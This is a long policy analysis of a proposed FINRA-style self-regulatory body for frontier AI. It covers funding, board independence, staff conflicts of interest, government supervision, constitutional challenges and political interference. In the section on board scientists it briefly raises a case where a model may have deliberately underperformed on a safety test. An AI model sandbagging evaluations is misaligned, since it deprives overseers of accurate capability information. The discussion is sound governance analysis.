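| Voluntary dues to one body | Choosing a lenient assessor | Leave; vote on the budget; restrict access |
| Compulsory fees to one body | Choosing an assessor; leaving without losing the market | Influence the budget; restrict access |
| Fee per review, developer chooses | Withholding payment after a bad result, if it pays first | Choose a lenient assessor; offer repeat business; restrict access |
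| Levy on computing providers | Cutting off the money | Press for the minimum rate; restrict access |
| Central pool that assigns assessors | Choosing an assessor; promising it repeat business | Leave, if payment is optional; restrict access |
| Public money | Using its own payments as leverage | Lobby for budget cuts; restrict access |

Access remains in every row because no method of raising money obliges a developer to hand over its model, so access needs a separate rule. The European Union's Code of Practice, which sets out how developers can comply with its AI Act, contains one. Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026) reported that developers of models that could pose systemic risks need to give external evaluators free access for testing. The evaluator still pays nothing, but the developer can no longer withdraw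 access at will. Computing time needs a similar rule. If developers supplied the $100 million of computing in the example as a gift, a third of the body's resources would depend on their goodwill, however well the fees were designed.

### The case for industry money

Supporters of industry funding argue that a technical agency is hard to run on public money. Joseph Hoefer of Monument Advocacy, an advocacy firm, makes this case in *Trump's FINRA for AI sounds odd* (Washington Examiner, 2026). Private laboratories recruit at market salaries and AI capabilities can change faster than ordinary rulemaking, so he would pay for evaluators and testing equipment by charging members instead of relying on annual appropriations. He also worries about capture, because the body might begin with only a handful of members.

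Thomas says bluntly that Congress does not write laws that let civil servants earn $1 million. At half that pay, the 200 engineers in the example would cost $100 million less, but the body might not be able to hire them. An agency that needs Congress to approve its budget each year would also struggle to sign long-term computing contracts.

These are good reasons to charge the industry, but weaker reasons to let it control the money. Thomas accepts that Congress could in theory give a government regulator the same advantages, including industry fees and freedom from the usual pay scale. He objects that Congress has never done so for a direct regulator, whereas it has repeatedly done so for SROs. This is a fair reading of Congress's habits, but it does not rule out a private body that pays high salaries and is funded by a compulsory charge at a rate fixed in law.

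A Council on Foreign Relations proposal goes further by dividing the work according to who may pay for it. It compares companies that fund their own evaluators to issuers that pay for their own credit ratings. Only money from outside the industry would fund the specifications that define "safe" and "tested". Industry would pay to build and maintain shared testing equipment, possibly through an existing engineering body such as MLCommons.

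Having outside funders pay for writing specifications looks affordable, because the work takes few people and little computing. If 20 of the 200 engineers in the example did it, those funders would have to find $20 million a year. Having industry pay for the testing equipment is riskier than it looks, because a company that pays for the equipment can still limit how long testers use it, and a short test may miss abilities that a longer one would find. The industry's contribution would therefore have to be compulsory and fixed before anyone knew which model would be tested next.

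## Who sits on the board and who works for the body

A fixed, compulsory charge would stop a developer from punishing the body by withholding money, but developers could still try to influence who runs it. The board approves the rules and settles disputes about enforcement, so a company with enough allies on the board could get favorable decisions without threatening the budget.

The number of seats each group holds determines who can win a vote, but how members are appointed and what they must do to stay on the board can also affect how they vote. An outsider who needs the industry's support for a second term has a reason not to upset it, and an outsider the industry can dismiss has a stronger one. Long terms reduce this pressure. Staggered terms, which end in different years, stop any one coalition from replacing the whole board at once.

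### How FINRA fills its board

FINRA currently lists 11 public governors, 10 industry governors and the chief executive on its board. Thomas reports 12 public and 10 industry governors, which was correct in September 2024, when FINRA described a 23-member board that included the chief executive. Around 2017, Stoltmann and Edwards counted 13 public governors and 10 from industry in *FINRA Governance Review*, so the public governors' lead over industry has shrunk from three seats to one.

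Public governors outnumber industry governors by 11 to 10, the smallest lead that FINRA's *By-Laws of the Corporation* permit. They hold only half of the board's 22 seats, so if the chief executive sided with all the industry governors, the vote would be tied. Public governors could also lose a vote if some of them were absent. A meeting needs only half of them to be valid, so ten industry governors could outvote six public ones.

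Member firms elect seven of the industry governors, in categories based on size. According to FINRA's *Election Notice* (2026), the 156 large firms fill three seats, the 2,847 small firms fill three, and mid-size firms fill one. A nominating committee can propose candidates, and anyone else can get onto the ballot with signatures from 3% of the firms in the category, which is five large firms or 86 small ones.

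The board appoints the other three industry governors and all the public governors from the committee's candidates. Public governors must make up at least half of the committee, and the chief executive can't sit on it. Governors serve staggered three-year terms, with a limit of two in a row. Removing a governor takes two-thirds of the governors in office, or 15 votes on a full board, so neither side can do it alone.

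FINRA's chair can come from the industry. Scott Curtis, chair since February 2025, is chief operating officer of Raymond James Financial. FINRA announced in July 2026 that large firms had re-elected him as a governor. The chair has little formal power beyond presiding and adding items to the agenda. Even so, the AI equivalent would be a senior OpenAI executive chairing the body that tests OpenAI's models.

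To count as independent, a public governor of FINRA can't have been an officer, employee or controlling owner of a brokerage within the past year, and must have no "material business relationship" with one. The by-laws don't define that phrase, and they don't automatically treat an independent director of a brokerage as an industry governor.

A brokerage executive can therefore retire and qualify as a public governor about a year later. The current public governors include a former chief financial officer of Piper Sandler and a retired chief information officer of Morgan Stanley, as well as former regulators and the general counsel of a Texas teachers' pension fund. Nothing suggests that the two former executives vote with the industry. But public governors outnumber industry governors by only one, so a single public governor who still thought like a broker could change a result.

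Stoltmann and Edwards, writing for an association of lawyers who represent investors against brokers, object to this kind of appointment. Their main example is William Heyman, then FINRA's chairman. He had joined the board of FINRA's predecessor as an industry governor. That body reclassified him as "non-industry" in 2005 and "public" in 2006, although his employer had not changed. He also sat on the board of a bank that owned a FINRA member. FINRA's spokeswoman replied, according to FA Magazine, that every governor must serve without bias, whatever their classification.

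That reply doesn't address the vague definition, which would be easy to fix. Nasdaq, for example, limits how much of a person's professional revenue can come from some services to people at brokerages, with a threshold of 20%, and looks back three years for certain other ties. An AI body could list the relationships that disqualify a candidate, including shares, research grants, consulting and free computing time. It could also let outsiders nominate some governors. In 2007, Massachusetts' securities regulator proposed that investor groups such as the Consumer Federation of America help choose FINRA's public governors.

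In *How to Design a Better AI Regulator*, a podcast by Klonick, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), Kat Duffy of the Council on Foreign Relations argues a broader criticism, that a public majority protects the public only if its members' incentives differ from the industry's. Vinh Nguyen, a former chief AI officer at the National Security Agency, adds that who sits on the board will hardly matter if the body lacks money, talent and binding access to models. He is right that a good board can't make up for missing access, but once the body has access, somebody has to decide how to use it.

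### Thomas's board, and the industry's veto

In April, Thomas wanted a board seat for every member firm. By July he had changed his mind and proposed that developers elect a smaller group of industry governors. He thinks elections make it harder for one company to push rules that favor itself and keep the board to a workable size. Each founding developer might still get its own seat for a transitional period.

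Elections will dilute the largest companies' power less in AI than at FINRA, which has thousands of members. With three developers and three seats, each developer would probably get one seat. With eight developers and five seats, a coalition of five companies could win every seat if a simple majority decided each one. Thomas does not specify a voting method. The body could follow FINRA, which reserves seats by firm size, and keep a seat for the newest or smallest members.

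Independent governors would outnumber industry governors by two or three. They would serve staggered terms longer than a president's four years, and only the board could remove them. Thomas wants this protection partly because presidents can now dismiss the heads of independent agencies at will. He doesn't say how large a vote removal would take. On a board of seven independent and five industry governors, the industry governors would need two independents to remove a critic by simple majority, and three if removal took a two-thirds vote.

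Thomas's most unusual rule is for choosing independent governors. A committee with an independent majority would nominate candidates, and each would need votes from a majority of the industry governors and a majority of the sitting independents. The supervisor could veto the winner but would not have to confirm anyone. He argues that this is the most reliable way to find independent governors whom the industry respects.

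Thomas's rule also gives the industry a veto over its own overseers. On the 12-member board, three industry governors could reject any candidate, though the industry couldn't appoint one without the independent governors' consent. FINRA's industry governors have no such veto, because the public governors and the chief executive can outvote them if they all attend and agree.

This conflicts with the kind of governor Thomas wants. He looks for "adversarial-oversight skills" and compares the ideal governor to an activist investor, who buys into a company and then presses its managers to change course. AI developers' representatives would be most likely to reject a candidate with a record of pressing developers in this way. The candidates who pass may be competent people whom nobody strongly opposes.

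The industry could gain as much by delaying appointments as by rejecting candidates. If independents served six-year terms, a little more than one of the seven would leave each year. Industry governors who blocked every replacement for two years would eliminate the independents' lead. FINRA's by-laws reduce this danger by letting a governor stay until a successor qualifies. Thomas's rule could also limit the industry to, say, two rejections per vacancy, after which the independents alone would choose. With a single non-renewable term, no sitting governor would have to seek the industry's approval again.

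The dual vote can't select the first independents, because no independents would be on the board yet to take part. Thomas suggests that the statute name them or create a committee of industry, supervisor, civil-society and political representatives to pick them. This first choice deserves more attention than any later one, because these governors would help approve their successors.

### Scientists or skeptics

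Hassabis wants Turing Award winners and other technical experts on the board, but Thomas thinks the board doesn't need them. In his design, technical staff draft the rules and separate enforcement staff do the testing and audits. Board members only approve rules and decide disputes, so he would choose them for judgment and political skill as well as fluency in AI.

Whether the board needs scientists depends on what it will have to decide. A governor with no research background could ask why a developer had refused a test or why staff had dropped an inquiry, but would struggle if the developer and the staff disagreed about whether a model had deliberately underperformed on the test. A few scientists on the board would help with such disputes, provided they were free of business ties, but leading AI researchers often have consulting work, shares or former students at the developers.

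A board with a skeptical majority and a scientific minority seems better than one made up only of skeptics or only of scientists. FINRA's record supports having a skeptical majority, because its examiners often had the relevant facts but failed to follow up on them.

### What FINRA missed

In 2009 FINRA's board asked four of its public governors to review how examiners had missed two enormous frauds. For their report (FINRA, 2009), outside lawyers read the examination files and conducted 60 interviews, but only with people who still worked for FINRA.

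R. Allen Stanford's companies used a Houston brokerage to sell certificates of deposit issued by his bank in Antigua. The brokerage was a member of the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD), FINRA's predecessor. Between 2003 and 2005, the NASD received credible warnings from at least five sources. One of them, a self-described insider, sent an anonymous letter calling the business a "massive Ponzi scheme". An analyst in Washington had learned in training that certificates of deposit were generally not securities, so he concluded that the NASD had no jurisdiction and passed the letter to the SEC. The Dallas office, which examined the brokerage, did not see the letter until May 2009.

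In July 2005 the SEC's Fort Worth office sent the Dallas staff a five-page letter explaining why the bank's returns were "too good to be true". Dallas staff cut the resulting investigation short, again because they doubted their jurisdiction, and the brokerage paid a $10,000 fine for its advertising. Senior management in Washington did not receive the letter until December 2008. Customers' holdings of the certificates grew from about $1.5 billion in October 2004 to about $7.2 billion in February 2009, when the SEC stopped the scheme.

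FINRA's *Testimony Before the Committee on Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs* recounts that examiners had visited Bernard Madoff's brokerage at least every other year for two decades. But his fraud was in his investment advisory business, which FINRA had no authority to regulate. He kept that business on a separate floor and left it off his filings. The reviewers found no sign that anyone had warned FINRA, but they did find that examiners had seen but not pursued large, recurring payments to a related firm that brought in Madoff's investors.

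Jurisdiction explains much of the Madoff failure but less of the Stanford one. Stanford was the sole director of his brokerage, so staff could have questioned him personally about the certificates. They did not understand how far their authority went, which was a failure of training. The staff were also inexperienced. About half of the Dallas staff had resigned after a change of director in 2003, and three of the four examiners on the 2005 team had been there for less than a year.

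Other failures were management's responsibility, and ultimately the board's. FINRA had no criteria for escalating serious allegations to senior managers and no database that showed examiners every complaint about a firm. It spent most of its examination effort on routine visits, which relied mainly on what firms told it. The reviewers recommended a fraud unit, better training and checks of firms' data against outside sources. In *Statement From FINRA Chairman and CEO Richard G. Ketchum*, Ketchum accepted that the examination program had shortcomings.

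None of these findings involves industry governors protecting a member, so a larger public majority might have changed little. A scandal from the 1990s is better evidence about the board. Academics discovered that NASD members had colluded to keep trading profits high. Stoltmann and Edwards say the NASD had known the facts for a long time and done nothing to protect the public. The NASD then agreed to a non-industry majority on its board.

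Critics still think FINRA is too gentle. In *A FINRA for AI?*, Kahn (2026) cites FINRA's former enforcement chief, Brad Bennett, who has said that some large brokerages find an occasional multimillion-dollar fine cheaper than compliance. Kahn also reports that SLCG, a firm that advises securities litigators, analyzed FINRA's power to label high-risk brokerages as "restricted". FINRA labeled none in the first year, while SLCG thought at least 13 qualified. SLCG's clients gain from tougher enforcement, which could bias its estimate, but the absence of any labels is still hard to dismiss.

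### Staff who come from the industry and go back to it

Bernerd Young, the Dallas director who left in 2003, became head of compliance at Stanford's brokerage in 2006. The reviewers found nothing to suggest that his presence had compromised later examinations, though their lawyers did not interview him. Such movement of people between a regulator and the companies it regulates is called the "revolving door".

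The prospect of a future job may lead officials to go easy on a likely employer, or to work harder to show how good they are. deHaan, Kedia and colleagues (2015) tested both possibilities in *The revolving door and the SEC's enforcement outcomes*. They traced the careers of 336 SEC lawyers who had worked on 284 civil cases about misleading accounts between 1990 and 2007. They compared the outcomes of cases handled by lawyers who later joined private law firms with those of other cases, using measures such as the share of investors' losses the SEC recovered and whether it charged the chief executive.

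Lawyers who later left for law firms generally enforced the law more aggressively. The pattern did not hold everywhere, and there were signs of leniency among lawyers based in Washington. The study was observational, so the prospect of a job offer may not have caused the tougher enforcement. Ambitious lawyers may both push harder and get better offers.

The evidence on patent examiners is more worrying. Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018), in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, found that examiners granted significantly more patents to the firms that later hired them. They were also lenient toward other prospective employers, and most lenient when those firms were hiring.

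The difference may depend partly on who the next employer is. An SEC lawyer can impress a law firm by beating its clients in court, because the firm sells that skill. A patent examiner who rejects an application mostly disappoints the applicant. An AI tester could be in either position. A developer's safety team might well want to hire a tester who found a flaw everyone else had missed, but there are only a few such employers, and the tester would be judging all their models.

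Good pay at the body would make leaving less attractive, which is one argument for Thomas's $1 million benchmark. Nguyen complains that developers hire the competent auditors and then ask why there are none outside. Pay alone won't remove the conflict of interest, though, because developers also offer shares. Suppose an engineer joined the body with $5 million of a former employer's stock. A bad test result that cut the share price by 10% would cost that engineer $500,000, or half a year's pay at Thomas's benchmark. Staff should have to sell such holdings before they work on any developer's model. If they can't sell quickly, as with some unlisted shares, they should not assess that company or its direct rivals.

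A cooling-off period would make staff wait before joining a company they had assessed. Recruiting people on those terms would be hard without paying them while they waited. In the earlier example of 200 engineers on $1 million each, if 20 left every year and all took a paid year off, the cost would be $20 million, or about 7% of the $300 million budget. Six months would cost half as much and might be better value, since technical knowledge in AI goes out of date quickly. The rule would probably need to be in the statute, because California, where several leading developers have their headquarters, generally refuses to enforce contracts that restrict a person's next job.

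Strict rules can also exclude people the body needs. Kahn reports that the Trump administration replaced its first choice to lead CAISI because he had worked for Anthropic. A published rule on which cases former employees must avoid would protect the body's independence better than a ban that officials could apply to one company's alumni and not another's.

Thomas would have developers' employees work for the body temporarily, on secondment. He would put them on the committees that draft rules, where current knowledge is most useful. But the developer will still decide their next promotion, so they may favor wording that suits its methods. It would be safer for secondees to advise on drafts while permanent staff write them and publish the changes each company requested. Secondees should never see a rival's unreleased model.

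He would also keep enforcement staff separate from the technical staff who design the tests. The body can then discover that a test is poor, because the people running it have no stake in defending it. Duffy would go further and have one group define what counts as safe and another do the evaluating. Both arrangements require close contact between the groups, since a tester who doesn't understand a test's purpose may misread the result.

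Thomas's last staffing idea is for safety officers inside the developers to form a committee across companies with a direct line to the board. The officers might also need a license from the body to sign off evaluations. A license would give them something to lose if they approved bad work, and a credential they could take to another employer. The direct line would help with the problem FINRA had in Dallas, where a serious warning stayed with local staff for more than three years.

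### The names under discussion for SAFA

SAFA's founders have been choosing leaders without any of these rules. Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL, OpenAI, Anthropic Are Reportedly Building Their Own AI Safety Watchdog* repeats names from The Information's September report, which relied on unnamed sources. No appointment in the table is confirmed.

| Post | People reportedly considered | Background |
|---|---|---|
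| Chief executive | Sriram Krishnan | Former venture capitalist and AI adviser in the Trump administration |
| Chief executive | Arati Prabhakar | Former director of the White House science office under President Biden |
| Chair | Condoleezza Rice | Former Secretary of State |
| Chair | David Friedberg | Entrepreneur and venture capitalist |
| Scientific adviser | Beth Barnes | Founder and head of METR |
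| Scientific adviser | Paul Christiano | Adviser to CAISI and recent appointee to the OpenAI foundation's board |

Accounts differ on how far the talks had gone. ETV Bharat wrote that the companies had already approached Krishnan and Prabhakar. 李 wrote that the working group had not formally contacted some of the people on the list, and that it was unclear whether all of them were still being considered.

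The proposed leaders come from both political parties, which might help SAFA survive a change of government. The scientific advisers know how to test models, but each has a tie that a good conflict-of-interest rule would have to address. Christiano would be advising on standards for OpenAI while serving on its foundation's board. Under FINRA's wording, he might not count as an industry representative if he were classed as an independent director. Barnes's organization depends on developers for access and could become one of the evaluators whose work SAFA supports. These ties need not disqualify the advisers, who would have less power than governors, but they would be good reasons to step aside from particular decisions.

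### Rules as a weapon against rivals

SAFA's founders will help write standards for their competitors, whoever leads the body. 李 reports fears that it could raise barriers to entry and shut open-source developers out of standard-setting. SAFA would write the benchmarks that determine which models need assessment. If their models became capable enough, Meta and the open-model developers left out of the planned first round could later come under rules the founders had already helped write.

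An incumbent could gain from this by supporting rules that look fair, such as a reporting duty that its existing compliance department already meets, or a required safeguard that works only when the developer keeps control of the model. Requiring such a safeguard would effectively prohibit open weights, because a developer can't monitor or update copies that other people run. Thomas expects rivalry to help enforcement, since each company will want the body to scrutinize the others. The same motive would lead each company to support rules that burden its rivals more.

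Thomas would let the supervisor set the membership threshold, and he wants membership to include start-ups that train frontier models, so that they can vote. He argues that taking part costs little compared with frontier-scale computing. That is persuasive for a start-up training its own frontier model, but less so for a small company that adapts someone else's open model and has no comparable budget.

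Thomas deals with open-weight models separately. Companies that deploy them would follow the supervisor's rules and have no vote in the SRO, so their rivals would not write those rules directly. The supervisor could keep a public register of approved open models and test them at public expense, which would spare each user the cost of repeating the tests. If a model failed, whoever submitted it would pay for the retest. A company using an approved model would have to attest that it had not weakened the safeguards.

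Public testing addresses the complaint about cost better than the complaint about representation. Hassabis would include open-source representatives on the board, where they could object to a rule before it took effect, but one or two seats would not let them block it. They would have more influence if the body also had to publish an estimate of what each proposed rule would cost a small or open-weight developer, along with any cheaper test that staff had rejected.

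## What government oversight adds and where it can fail

Government oversight gives a small developer that loses a board vote someone outside the standards body to complain to. The government supervisor can also stop the industry from running the body for its own benefit. But oversight can expose the body to political pressure, because the supervisor's officials work for a president who may favor some developers.

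### What each power prevents

Thomas would give the supervisor all the powers in the table.

| Power | What the body could do without it |
|---|---|
| Approve or edit rules | Adopt a test that every member already passes |
| Order a rule by a deadline | Write the few rules the statute demands, then stop |
| Approve the budget | Save members money by leaving testers short of computing time |
| Hear appeals | Punish a rival of the leading members on weak evidence |
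| Enforce the rules directly | Ignore a violation by an influential member |
| Examine and sanction the body | Neglect its duties at no cost |
| Set the membership threshold | Burden newcomers and exempt friends |

A supervisor with only some of these powers would miss some failures or be unable to correct them. Suppose a standards body's staff learn that a large developer skipped a required biology test, and its board drops the case. Reviewing the body's rules would not expose the problem, because the rule was sound, and the developer has no reason to appeal. The supervisor would probably find out only if it could examine the body's files, and it could do little unless it could also enforce the rule itself or penalize the body.

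Thomas expects the body to handle examinations and lighter sanctions, such as extra tests for a borderline model. The supervisor would save its resources for violations that warrant a suspension or a large fine. This division of work succeeds only if the body believes the supervisor would step in, and supervisors can be slow. The SEC took more than three years to stop Allen Stanford's scheme after its staff warned FINRA's predecessor about it.

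### Rewriting a rule or sending it back

The SEC can "abrogate, add to, and delete from" the rules of any SRO it supervises. If FINRA proposed a weak rule, the SEC could write a stronger one itself.

The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) has less power over the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), the power grid's SRO. FERC can order NERC to propose a standard on a particular matter and can approve the result or send it back, but it can't write the standard itself. Thomas adds that FERC can't impose consequences if NERC responds inadequately, so NERC could resist by returning a slightly altered draft each time.

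FERC's power is useful even when the industry broadly agrees that it needs a rule. In March 2014, after gunmen damaged a substation in California, FERC gave NERC 90 days to propose standards for physical security. NERC met the deadline, and FERC approved the standard that November. Eight months is quick for a power grid standard, but a frontier developer might release two or three models in that time. If a regulator sent a draft AI standard back even once, the final version could arrive after the model that prompted it was obsolete.

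Thomas would combine the two arrangements by letting the supervisor request a rule on a stated topic by a statutory deadline, and write its own if the self-regulatory organization (SRO) failed to respond adequately. He thinks that without these powers, an SRO's best strategy is to satisfy the statute once and then stop, but that developers who expect the government to write a rule would rather write it themselves.

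The power to edit also lets a politically minded supervisor take over the drafting. Thomas would confine edits to subjects the statute lists, require public comment and a reasoned explanation, and let courts settle disputes. Those limits would delay good edits as well as bad ones. The delay seems acceptable for most rules, but the statute would need a faster route for newly discovered dangers.

### What the Constitution requires

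The private nondelegation doctrine makes government supervision legally necessary. *The Private Nondelegation Doctrine* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) traces it to two coal cases. In 1936 the Supreme Court struck down a law that let large coal producers and mine workers negotiate wages and hours that bound smaller producers. The Court objected that Congress had given power over businesses to their competitors. In 1940 it upheld a revised law that let boards of producers propose minimum prices, which a federal commission could approve, reject or change.

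The Court applied the same reasoning in 2025, in *FCC v. Consumers' Research*. A private non-profit helps the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) calculate what telephone companies must pay into a fund for affordable service. The challengers complained that the FCC rubber-stamped the non-profit's figures. The Court replied that it was enough if the figures could not take effect without the agency's approval, "regardless of how freely given".

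A supervisor could therefore approve every rule within an hour of receiving it and probably still satisfy this part of the doctrine, but it would do nothing to prevent capture. Congress would have to require more than the Constitution does, for instance by making the supervisor publish its reasons for approving a rule and its answers to the main objections.

The litigation over horse racing suggests that the supervisor should also be able to change the standards body's rules. In 2020 Congress created the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, a private non-profit that writes and enforces national rules on doping and racetrack safety under the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). According to FBT Gibbons' *Off to the Races* (2026), the Fifth Circuit appeals court ruled in November 2022 that the FTC had too little control over those rules. Congress quickly gave the FTC the power to "abrogate,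 add to, and modify" them, copying the SEC's relationship with FINRA. All three appeals courts that have considered the amended rulemaking structure have upheld it. An AI statute that gave the supervisor only FERC's weaker power would invite a similar challenge, which a statute modeled on the SEC's power would probably survive.

### Who may punish a developer

Enforcement is less settled. On June 11, 2026, the Fifth Circuit struck down the horseracing authority's enforcement powers. The authority can investigate, impose fines and sue in federal court without asking the FTC first. The FTC can reverse a penalty on appeal, but the penalty usually applies in the meantime, and a trainer who can't work may settle before the appeal ends. The court thought this review came too late to put the FTC in charge.

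The Sixth Circuit had disagreed in December 2025, reasoning that the authority's penalties were subject to review and that the FTC could write rules to tighten its control, such as requiring the authority to seek permission before bringing a case. The Eighth Circuit had also upheld the law in 2024, but the Supreme Court then told the lower courts to reconsider in light of *Consumers' Research*, and by July 2026 the Eighth Circuit had not issued a new opinion. Parties from the Fifth and Sixth Circuit cases, including the US government, asked the Supreme Court to hear the cases. Their petitions were pending on September 8, according to the Congressional Research Service. The Fifth Circuit has suspended its ruling in the meantime.

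FINRA has faced a similar challenge from Alpine Securities, a brokerage it tried to expel through an expedited process. In November 2024 the federal appeals court in Washington unanimously blocked FINRA from expelling Alpine before SEC review. The judges split 2–1 on FINRA's broader authority, and the majority did not decide whether FINRA's officers need a constitutional appointment, according to Sidley's *Securities Enforcement and Regulatory Update* (2024). The dissenting judge objected that the SEC does not control FINRA's investigations, prosecutions or initial decisions, according to Carlton Fields' *Piecing Alpine Together*.

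On June 2, 2025, the Supreme Court declined to hear Alpine's appeal. Venable's *Supreme Court Denies Certiorari to Decide FINRA Authority* (2025) notes that the denial left FINRA's structure intact but did not rule out later challenges. FINRA changed its rules so that an expedited expulsion takes effect only after SEC review. A district court dismissed Alpine's remaining constitutional claims in 2026, and Alpine had not filed an appeal when AltsWire's *Court Dismisses Alpine's Constitutional Challenge to FINRA Authority* appeared.

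A body that decides whether a frontier model may enter the market would have a power much like expulsion. It could block sales without punishing the developer, who can't sell the model while waiting for approval. The safest design would let the body test the model and recommend a decision, and require the government supervisor to confirm any refusal before it took effect. Confirming every refusal would take more of the supervisor's time than hearing appeals, but refusals should be rare.

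### Is FINRA itself unconstitutional?

The Washington Legal Foundation, a conservative legal group, thinks a FINRA for AI would violate the Constitution's Appointments Clause however carefully it was drafted (Morgan, 2026, *One Problem with a FINRA-Like Regulator for Frontier AI*). Under the clause, the president normally nominates people who wield significant federal power and the Senate confirms them, although Congress can let the president, a department head or a court appoint lesser officers. FINRA's officials enforce federal securities law, but none of them were appointed in any of these ways. The foundation made the same argument in a supporting brief in *Kielczewski v. SEC*, filed a few weeks before Morgan wrote in August 2026.

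Close supervision is the usual reply, and it is a good answer to the nondelegation objection because the government makes the decision and the private body only assists. It only partly answers Morgan's objection, which concerns how officials are appointed. If FINRA's staff are federal officers, SEC supervision does not make their appointments valid. Supervision helps if it leaves them so little independent power that they aren't officers.

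Courts may first ask whether the body is private or part of the government. In a 1995 case about Amtrak, the passenger railroad, the Supreme Court looked at whether Congress had created the corporation, whether it served government objectives, and whether the government had permanent authority to appoint most of its directors. In a second Amtrak case, in 2015, the Court also considered how far the government controlled Amtrak's budget and daily operations. Thomas's body would probably count as private under the test for directors, since the supervisor could veto independent governors but not choose them, but tight government control of its budget would suggest that it was part of the government.

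The lawyers who reviewed the *Alpine* dismissal for AltsWire considered it consistent with how federal courts handled earlier constitutional challenges to FINRA. Morgan's claim is therefore a minority position so far, but investors and developers would have to plan for the chance that the Supreme Court adopts it. A statute could limit the damage by providing that if a court struck down the body's enforcement powers, the supervisor would take them over and the testing would continue.

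Supervision can also slow self-regulation. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, notes that the original plan in 1934 was for stock exchanges to govern themselves while the SEC held its powers in reserve. In 1975, after the exchanges had fallen short, Congress made more of their rules and penalties subject to SEC approval or review. Each new check was reasonable but added procedure to a model whose main advantage was speed. Cato proposes leaving testing and standard-setting to private bodies, while an agency would either impose fines and block releases itself or promptly review those decisions.

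### Political interference

The checks that restrain the industry also let officials pressure the standards body. An administration could reject the body's budget, edit a test to suit a friendly developer, delay approval of a rule that a donor disliked, or insist on a test that only an unfriendly developer was likely to fail.

Independent agencies used to offer some protection, because the president could dismiss the heads of many of them only for a stated cause. President Trump removed Rebecca Slaughter from the FTC in March 2025 without alleging the misconduct that the statute requires. Thomas concludes from the resulting Supreme Court case, *Trump v. Slaughter*, that presidents can now remove the leaders of independent agencies at will. He therefore expects any supervisor to follow the party in power, and relies on the body's own board for independence.

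Thomas's rule that only the board may remove its members is sensible protection against a president, but it could create trouble in court. In explaining why the SEC controls FINRA better than the FTC controls the horseracing authority, the Fifth Circuit cited the SEC's powers to enforce the rules itself, cancel FINRA's registration and remove its directors. Under Thomas's proposal, the supervisor could enforce the rules directly and sanction the body, but could not remove board members. A developer based in Texas, such as SpaceX, could bring its challenge in the Fifth Circuit. One compromise would let the supervisor remove a board member for proven misconduct, after a hearing and subject to court review.

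In the Fable 5 episode, the government acted without a standards body in between. When the Commerce Department put export controls on Anthropic's models in June 2026, it had not published a test that the models had failed or one they could pass to become available again.

The controls may have been a sincere response to a security risk, but without published criteria, outsiders could not tell a security judgment from a political grudge, and Anthropic could not point to a rule the government had misapplied. Thomas recounts that the White House then applied similar pressure to OpenAI, which had not received the original order. A developer in that position has good reason to stay on friendly terms with the administration, regardless of what its models can do.

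The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) is meant to limit emergency restrictions directly. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes an emergency power for the Secretary of Commerce to suspend or restrict a model that poses an "imminent catastrophic risk". This power would be the only way for a federal official to restrict a model on that ground. A standards body would also help by producing test results that an administration would have to explain away.

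Each order would have to state its basis and the conditions for lifting it. A provisional order would expire after 45 days, and a final one after 90 unless the Secretary made a fresh finding. The developer could demand an expedited hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order. After the hearing, the developer could go to court. Congress would receive every order.

Anthropic's models were off for about two and a half weeks, so a provisional order could have kept them off for more than twice as long. But Anthropic would have had a written reason and somewhere to contest it. The phrase "on imminent-catastrophic-risk grounds" leaves a gap, because an official who cited a different reason, such as keeping a technology from a foreign rival, could presumably still use export controls. Closing that gap would mean amending export-control law as well.

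### Which agency should supervise

Since the president can control any of the candidate agencies, Thomas would choose among them by expertise and institutional fit. The SEC, the choice in the reported Treasury plan, has by far the most experience overseeing SROs, including reviewing their rules, inspecting them and hearing appeals. But it lacks the technical staff and security-clearance arrangements to judge a test for cyberattacks or biological weapons, so it might accept whatever the body's engineers told it.

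CAISI has the opposite strengths. It already tests frontier models, so it could repeat some of the body's tests and compare results, a central part of the Gujarat experiment. Thomas would separate CAISI's model-testing staff from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which does not regulate, and build a supervisor around them inside the Commerce Department. He admits that the department tends to favor industry. The department also imposed the export controls on Fable 5, so a developer might have to negotiate with one Commerce office while another judged its model.

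CAISI would also need much more money. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that a June 2026 draft of the legislation that later produced the FRONTIER Act offered CAISI $300 million over three years. At $100 million a year, CAISI would have a third of the illustrative budget for the body it would supervise. It can be smaller than that body, but it would have to compete with it for the same engineers.

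A new agency could combine legal and technical staff from the start, without the SEC's habits or Commerce's ties to industry. But Thomas thinks it would be the hardest option to get through Congress and could take years to set up. He rejects the FTC and the FCC as politically burdened, and multi-agency committees as cumbersome.

CAISI looks like the best near-term choice for supervisor, because a supervisor can learn to hear appeals faster than it can hire a team of model testers. Congress could borrow SEC staff to help write the procedures. It should also separate the people who supervise the standards body from the officials who decide on export controls.

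Cato proposes several specialized private bodies, each supervised by a different agency that already knows the subject. A cybersecurity body might answer to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and a biological one to the Department of Health and Human Services, while CAISI would set capability thresholds and a minimum level of testing for all of them. A political appointee who captured one body would not control the rest. But a general-purpose model can help with both hacking and biology, so its developer would have to satisfy several bodies at once. No existing agency is responsible for loss of control over a model, so that risk could easily go unsupervised.

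### A body with no government above it

SAFA, as planned, could still do useful work without a supervisor. Developers could agree on how to measure dangerous abilities, share incident reports, and let a common team test their models. SAFA could publicly name any member that refused a test. Large customers and insurers could require its approval, and Thomas suggests the government could do the same when it buys AI.

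Antitrust law limits what competitors may agree on. Courts judge most joint standard-setting by its overall effect on competition, so a shared test with published results is usually defensible. An agreement to delay products or shut out a rival is much riskier. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), steel companies packed the annual meeting of a private standards association with about 230 recruits to vote down plastic pipes for electrical wiring. The companies claimed immunity from an antitrust suit, arguing that this was political lobbying because many governments adopted the association's code as law. The Supreme Court rejected the claim. Developers who used SAFA to vote down open weights could face a similar suit.

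Thomas suggests a temporary workaround. The president could use the Defense Production Act, a law for organizing industry in the national interest, to sponsor a voluntary agreement exempt from antitrust liability. The developers could then write testing guidelines and submit them to CAISI. This could happen without new legislation, but the exemption would depend on the president's goodwill, and a developer could still decline to join.

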